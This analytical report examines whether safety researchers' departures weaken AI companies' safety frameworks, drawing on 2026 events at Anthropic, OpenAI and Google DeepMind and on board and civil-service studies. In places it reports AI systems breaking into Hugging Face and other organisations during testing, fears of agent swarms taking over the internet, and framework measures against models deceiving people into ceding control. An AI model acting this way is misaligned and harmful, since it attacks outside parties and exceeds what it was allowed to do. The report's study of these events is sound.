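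The first row is based on AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) describes the second version's measures on deception as a response to the theoretical problem that models might one day trick people into giving up control.

iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that version 3.0 covered manipulation for the first time. OpenAI had taken persuasion out of its own framework five months earlier. The two companies were competing in the same market, so competition alone can't have dictated what either of them wrote on the subject.

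A safety framework can become longer without becoming stricter. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its misalignment levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and gives no explicit criteria for acceptable risk at those levels. Google DeepMind (2025) also said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. The new definitions might exclude some models that the old ones would have covered.

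Version 3.1 extended the security standard to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the update was an improvement, but the governance section is thin and the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. Zhu found that developers often leave out smaller weakenings when they explain a revision, so the table may be missing some.

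There is no known wave of safety departures from Google DeepMind during the period covered by these revisions. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Four Flynn, Helen King and Anca Dragan wrote the announcement of version 3.0, but that is little evidence of how many of their colleagues stayed. If the safety staff were stable, the framework fits the loss-of-advocates account, which predicts that developers that keep their safety staff weaken their commitments less often. Google DeepMind's parent company also dropped its weapons pledge in the same period, which doesn't fit that account.

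How much each commitment restricted Google may better explain the difference. The pledge ruled out a type of government work, whereas the framework's strictest requirements apply only to models with dangerous capabilities. Version 2.0 also came out a week before an international AI summit in Paris, which gave Google a reason to announce something. Anthropic also weakened its commitments without an exodus, drafting version 3 of its RSP over a year in which much of its safety staff remained.

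### Stricter measures after Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

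Anthropic went further on 30 November, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. It had already moved dozens, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

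Coxon's resignation could plausibly have contributed. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that his post had more than 170 million views within about a week, and that politicians and celebrities were discussing his departure. The resignation might also have affected recruitment. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says rivals then become more interested in that practice. If recruits' reasons for joining can change what companies do, a widely publicized resignation might too, though Amodei doesn't make that argument.

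The timing is less persuasive on closer inspection because, although three days is long enough to finish an essay, a company is unlikely to have conceived and approved such a plan that quickly. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and he had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it too. They said that society might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, but that competition was an obstacle to any company acting alone.

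At OpenAI, Sam Altman said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those discussions presumably began before Coxon's post.

Some delays also came before he resigned. In an October reply to a critic, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei said that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against their use for hacking. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development before releasing the model in early September.

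### Incidents, politics and the resignations

Coxon wasn't the first to leave with a warning. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he resigned from OpenAI because he lost faith that it would make responsible decisions about AGI. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, and the company published a weaker RSP fifteen days later. The limited effect of these two resignations suggests that resigning with a warning is not enough to make a company more careful.

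The safety record had changed by September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents, beginning with OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. On 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed three intrusions that its Gemini model had made in May.

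Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The other was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

He still said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the training delay. The two statements are compatible, since an attack by a rival's agents in July could have changed his general view without a new incident at Anthropic triggering the delay. But he made the second statement eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when he had good reason to reassure investors that the company wasn't hiding a breach. His denial also doesn't rule out that the resignations influenced the decision.

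Political attention is harder to assess. More politicians were discussing AI risk than ever, but the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess, and President Trump rejected a slowdown. Understanding AI predicted that nobody would force the companies to change in the next few months. The companies may still have wanted to act before Congress returned. More than 1,300 of their employees had already asked for ways to slow down.

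In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto suggests that people were ready to listen to Amodei partly because of Coxon's resignation and what others had done before he spoke. This is probably the best argument that the resignation had influence. It may have affected when Amodei spoke and how well people received his proposal, but his reasons for the proposal were the incidents and the speed of progress. Internal drafts from before 9 September would show how much of the plan already existed.

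Coxon's departure is also a poor test of whether losing advocates weakens commitments, because he worked on pretraining and had no role in defending a safety framework. The departures at OpenAI are a better test. Joshua Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, who had both led safety teams, left or announced their exits in July. In September the company still gave Astra its highest risk rating, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, after it had dismissed three safety researchers and David Robinson had resigned, it announced a broader programme for outside evaluators. Those departures didn't stop OpenAI from tightening some of its measures, although it might have tightened them more if those people had stayed.

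The halt in September also supports part of the loss-of-advocates account. KTVU reports that OpenAI acted on safety concerns its researchers raised. If so, researchers still at the company helped stop a release, and a company could lose that kind of influence when such people leave.

### Mądry's return

In October OpenAI brought back Aleksander Mądry, who had led its Preparedness team when it published its first safety framework. He had resigned in May, almost two years after the company moved him to other work. La Nación (2026) reports that he said little at the time about why he left, but wrote that AI would have some of its greatest effects on the economy and that he wanted to invent and build what should come next.

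On 19 October Mądry announced that his departure had turned out to be "more of a sabbatical". He wrote that making AI more useful had seemed the most important thing to work on when he left, but that progress had since entered a "different regime" and safety had to become a central priority. Pachocki said he had asked Mądry to come back and work with him on the pace of progress and how it should influence OpenAI's strategy. Altman thanked Mądry for accepting the request and called the safety and security challenges "immense".

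By his own account, then, Mądry didn't leave in protest, and in May he was no longer in charge of a safety commitment. A chronology that counted him as a safety advocate lost in May and regained in October would be misleading.

Mądry's return suggests that staffing can follow a company's priorities as well as influence them. Pachocki signed the July statement on pacing months before Mądry rejoined him, so OpenAI's interest in the subject helped to bring Mądry back. Whether Mądry can strengthen a commitment depends partly on his authority. He advises the chief scientist on strategy, but his new role is not known to include running the team that tests models against the Preparedness Framework.

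### Temporary measures and written promises

Delaying a training run makes a company's conduct stricter for a while, but it doesn't restore a promise unless the company also commits to doing the same next time. None of the main promises that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dropped is known to have returned to a written safety framework by the start of December 2026.

The pledge Anthropic dropped tied a pause to test results. In November, Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay beyond January if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. He also wrote that if the company ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". He did not specify in either statement what evidence would lead Anthropic to extend the delay or stop, so outsiders would find it difficult to show that it had broken either commitment.

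Amodei described the measures as first steps that "we hope to formalize over time". He evidently didn't regard the removal of the pledge as a mistake, since in October he had defended the changes in version 3 of the RSP as necessary for flexibility. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies and had cited the change as evidence against Anthropic's claim to put safety first.

Amodei now wants the law to block companies from training or deploying models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to Anthropic's old pledge, which applied only to itself and which it dropped in February. He argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough, because a single company that ignores the standards could endanger everyone.

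The voluntary version is also weaker than the proposed law in at least one respect. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model for research to improve future models. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait, which it says it may extend later. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use.

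The training delay is modest compared with Anthropic's speedup. The Associated Press reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, which it didn't, working at double speed for the other 46 weeks would produce nearly 1.8 times the previous year's progress.

Investors do not seem to have reacted badly to the delay. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though the rise could have had many causes. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion from its share sale, which may have made a delay easier to afford. If so, the common-cause account can explain some tightening of commitments as well as weakening, because a company under less financial pressure can be more cautious.

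Anthropic and OpenAI have both already scaled back the promise of embedded evaluators in practice. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* attributes this to the companies' need to protect their intellectual property. At Anthropic, the change can be explained without a loss of advocates, since the chief executive who made the promise was still in charge.

Moving staff could have a more lasting effect than the delay. If more than 100 people stay in safety work after January and have some say over the next revision of the RSP, Anthropic should find its commitments harder to weaken, according to the loss-of-advocates account. But management chose who moved and can move them back, perhaps as soon as pretraining begins.

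## Evidence from company boards and government agencies

It is rarely possible to separate the effect of a departure from its causes in individual cases at AI developers. Researchers who study company boards and government agencies have the same difficulty, but they can compare thousands of departures, including some that had nothing to do with policy.

### Sudden deaths of directors

*The value of independent directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) studied how US share prices reacted when a company director died suddenly between 1994 and 2007. Of the 229 directors, 108 were independent, meaning they didn't work for the company or have other ties to it. Part of an independent director's job is to check the chief executive's decisions, which makes the role roughly comparable to a safety team's.

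The deaths of independent directors caused their companies' shares to fall by 0.85% on average, according to HKUST (2011), a university in Hong Kong. That is a loss of about $35 million for a company of average size in the sample.

When a director dies of a heart attack, the fall in share price reflects how much value investors expected the company to lose without her, because her death reveals nothing about the company. A fall after a resignation could also reflect suspicion that she left because of problems there. The fall after a death therefore supports the loss-of-advocates account.

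This works only if the death was a surprise. If a director had been ill for months, investors would already have reacted and the company might have found a successor. An early draft, *The Value of Independent Directors* (Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen, 2008), excluded deaths from cancer, suicide and complications of surgery, as well as any case where news reports disagreed about whether the death was sudden.

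Some directors mattered much more than others. According to HKUST, shares fell further if the director had held the swing vote, chaired the board or sat on the audit committee. If the current chief executive had appointed the director, the return was 1.8 percentage points higher. This difference is more than twice the average fall, so investors apparently saw little loss in such cases. *Powerful independent directors* measures power by directors' positions in social networks and reports a similar pattern. The sudden deaths of powerful independent directors reduced a company's value significantly, but the deaths of other independent directors did not. If safety teams work in the same way, losing a head of safety whom executives chose for being agreeable may matter little.

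A death may also affect a company in ways that a resignation would not. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, describes research at Rice University on 296 deaths of independent directors between 2002 and 2012. Companies that lost a director made almost 4% fewer acquisitions afterwards than companies that had not, perhaps because the deaths reminded chief executives of their own mortality.

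Masulis and Zhang (2019), in *How valuable are independent directors?*, avoided this problem by studying directors who stayed on the board but were seriously distracted by outside events, as about 20% of independent directors are in a typical year. Those directors attended fewer meetings, and companies with more of them declined in value and operating performance. A chronology of formal exits would miss this kind of absence, and would also miss Ilya Sutskever's absence from OpenAI after November 2023.

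### Directors who leave before bad news

In *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017) asked whether independent directors leave because they expect trouble or whether their leaving causes it. Their 2015 draft, which contains the full figures, covers 7,154 departures of independent directors from US companies between 1999 and 2010.

Most departures are routine, so the researchers first had to find the surprising ones. They built a statistical model to predict how likely each director was to stay, based on factors such as age, other jobs and meeting attendance. One version also included the company's recent performance, because directors can lose their seats after poor results. The researchers counted a departure as a surprise if the director had a predicted chance above 75% of staying another year. About 30% of departures met that test.

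They then looked for bad events over the next 12 months: corrected accounts that involved irregularities, lawsuits alleging fraud, badly received acquisitions and extreme falls in the share price. At least one occurred in 18.8% of company-years in the sample. A surprise departure raised the probability by about three percentage points, but an expected departure didn't raise it.

That result fits both explanations. A board with an unexpected vacancy may make worse decisions, but a director may also leave early to protect her reputation or avoid the extra work of a crisis. To distinguish between the two, Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined the 124 departures in their sample that were due to death, which also leave a vacancy but are not a response to expected trouble. If vacancies caused bad events, those events should have increased after the deaths as well. The researchers found no significant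 increase overall, and concluded that directors were more probably leaving because they anticipated trouble.

The sample of deaths is too small to strongly support the second half of that conclusion. At the usual rate, about 23 of 124 companies would have a bad event in the following year. If a vacancy caused the whole three-point increase, about 27 would, and chance alone typically moves such a count by about four. When the researchers used only sudden deaths, they estimated an increase of 3.6 points, which was as large as the original association but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They considered this objection and replied that the estimates for lawsuits and corrected accounts were slightly negative. However, they could not rule out that losing the director caused extreme falls in the share price.

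The study is therefore good evidence that surprise departures are a warning sign, but it only weakly supports the idea that a director's absence does no harm in itself. Its findings need not conflict with Nguyen and Nielsen's. Fahlenbrach and colleagues point out that the median share price reaction in Nguyen and Nielsen's study was about zero, and that the average fall came from the loss of directors who were particularly important to their boards.

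For AI developers, this supports the protest account's order of events, in which the problem comes before the departure. The motive may be different, since a director can leave to protect her reputation without objecting to anything. Directors also rarely explained why they left. Among 361 departures whose announcements the researchers examined separately, only two of the surprise ones cited a disagreement with management, and most of the others gave no reason or a personal one. A bland farewell from a safety researcher would likewise be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

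### Officials who leave after an election

An election gives researchers a public date for a change of direction, which they usually lack when studying AI companies. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, used records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees and the military departments. They compared turnover in the first year of each new presidency with turnover in other years. They also compared agencies whose missions clashed with the president's politics with other agencies.

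The clearest effect was among the roughly 7,000 career officials in the Senior Executive Service, who work just below the political appointees. About 7.7% of them left in an ordinary year and 9.3% in a new president's first year, a difference of about 110 people. The estimated three-year departure rate rose from just under 20% to nearly 26% when the presidency changed hands and the agency was both at odds with the new president and a low priority for him. Elections had little effect on lower-ranking staff. Some middle managers were slightly more likely to stay, perhaps because they hoped to get their superiors' vacated jobs.

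Officials thus leave after a change of direction, and the exits are concentrated among people with influence over policy, as the protest account predicts. But the study doesn't show that these officials left on principle. New appointees often shut career staff out of decisions, so an official may leave because she has lost her influence, whatever she thinks of the policy.

The effect is also too small to see in one team. If eight senior officials each decide independently whether to leave, the chance that at least one leaves would rise from about 47% in an ordinary year to 54% in a new president's first year. If safety researchers respond to weakened commitments about as strongly as officials respond to elections, most departures around the time a commitment is weakened would have happened anyway.

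The effect of a clash with the president faded after about three years, and for senior officials it reversed in parts of the second term. Bolton and colleagues suggest that appointees may have come to trust the officials who remained, or that the replacements suited the administration better. Under the second explanation, resignations would fall because the officials most likely to object had already left. The same could be true at an AI developer whose safety staff stop resigning.

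### Officials who stay under the other party

Even in a new president's first year, more than 90% of senior career officials stayed. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) studied what happens to the work of people who stay under a president from the other party. They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found that the balance of Democrats and Republicans among career civil servants hardly changed when the presidency switched parties.

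The researchers measured the performance of 15,187 officers who oversee government contracts, using data on about 1.08 million contracts across two changes of president. They compared each officer's performance under a president from the officer's own party with the same officer's performance under a president from the other party. Under a president from the other party, cost overruns were higher by about 1% of a contract's initial value. On a $1 million contract, that would add roughly $11,000 to an average overrun of $186,000.

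The increase was concentrated in contracts above $25,000, where an officer's effort probably matters more. Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that politically mismatched officers got harder contracts or heavier workloads. In surveys, federal employees reported putting in more effort and identifying more with their organisation's mission when their own party held the White House. The researchers therefore think low morale is a likely cause.

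This complicates the loss-of-advocates account. If discouraged safety researchers test models less thoroughly, a commitment could erode while everyone who once defended it still works there, and persuading them to stay would achieve less than the number who stayed suggests. However, party membership is a crude measure of dissent, since a contract officer who votes for the other party may have no opinion about the contract. A safety researcher who disagrees with a launch might also respond by testing the model more thoroughly.

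### What carries over to AI developers

The results from boards depend partly on directors' power to vote, which safety staff usually lack. The death of a director with the swing vote can change a decision directly. Losing a safety researcher therefore probably has a smaller effect, which depends more on her standing with executives.

Share prices are also a poor measure of safety because they reflect what investors expect to earn. A promise to stop training may reduce those earnings, so the shares could rise when the promise's main defender leaves. If the price fell after a safety researcher died, that would show that investors valued her, perhaps for her technical skill, but not that any commitment had weakened.

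The civil servants in both government studies had legal protection against dismissal, which employees of AI companies generally lack. That protection makes it easier to disagree and stay, so the same disagreement would probably lead more people to leave an AI company, some of them involuntarily.

That protection has since weakened for some officials. In February 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule that moves career posts with influence over policy into a new category. According to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026), officials in these posts will lose the right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board if their agency suspends, demotes or fires them. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* reports that agencies had suggested moving about 50,000 posts,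 or 2% of the federal workforce. The federal personnel office, OPM, says the rule keeps whistleblower protections and bans loyalty tests. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) shows that opponents were challenging the rule in court in June.

If the rule survives, researchers could compare these officials with similar ones who kept their appeal rights. More exits or fewer objections among those who lost them would help show how much the older findings depended on job security, and so how far they apply to companies.

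### An equivalent study of AI developers

A study of AI developers would need absences unrelated to policy. Sudden deaths would be far too rare. If 300 people held senior safety posts and one in a thousand died each year, researchers would wait about three years for a single case. Temporary leave is more common, and the person comes back, so a commitment weakened by the absence should recover after the person returns.

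| Reason for absence | Include? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden death or accident | Yes | Nobody chooses the date |
| Parental leave | Yes, using the due date | She might delay her leave or return early to fight a change |
| Illness | Yes, unless overwork may have caused it | Commercial pressure could cause both the illness and the weakening |
| Move for a partner's job | Only with evidence of the partner's offer | Family reasons can hide a disagreement |
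| Exit soon after a first batch of shares | In a separate test | The hiring date sets the timing, but each person decides whether to go |
| Job at a rival | No | Someone unhappy with a decision is more likely to accept |
| Dismissal, reassignment or team closure | No | Management may already have decided to weaken the commitment |

Each developer would first name an owner for each safety commitment, meaning the person mainly responsible for it. At every model launch, researchers would compare the commitments whose owner was away with those whose owner was at work. Both groups come from the same company in the same week, so commercial pressure on the whole company can't explain a difference between them. Uneven pressure could, if it fell mostly on commitments whose owners happened to be away, but this should even out over many launches.

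The main outcome would be whether the company kept its promises for that launch, such as running a particular test, publishing the safety report on time or giving outside testers enough access. Reviewers who didn't know which owners were away would judge this from documents. Launches happen far more often than safety framework revisions, so they would provide many more observations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies miss 10% of their commitments when the owner is at work and 20% when the owner is away. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 130 cases with the owner away and nine times as many with the owner present. Five developers that each launched ten models a year, with ten commitments per launch and owners away for a tenth of the commitments, would supply 50 cases a year with the owner away. The study would take nearly three years,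 or longer because results from the same launch aren't independent.

Researchers could study ordinary resignations the way Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied directors' departures. They would use seniority, share-vesting schedules and the job market to predict who was likely to leave, then check whether surprise exits preceded missed promises more often than predictable exits did. If companies also missed promises when staff were merely on leave, that would support the view that commitments weaken when they lose their advocates. If companies missed promises only around surprise resignations, staff were probably reacting to trouble or anticipating it. Ruling out a common cause would still require a separate measure of commercial pressure.

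Studying leave would probably understate the effect of a permanent loss. The company usually has months to arrange cover, and colleagues can call the person on leave if something important comes up. Colleagues who provide cover may also neglect their own commitments, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups. If the study found no difference, it would show that a prepared company can manage without a particular advocate for a few months, but the company could still struggle after losing several at once.
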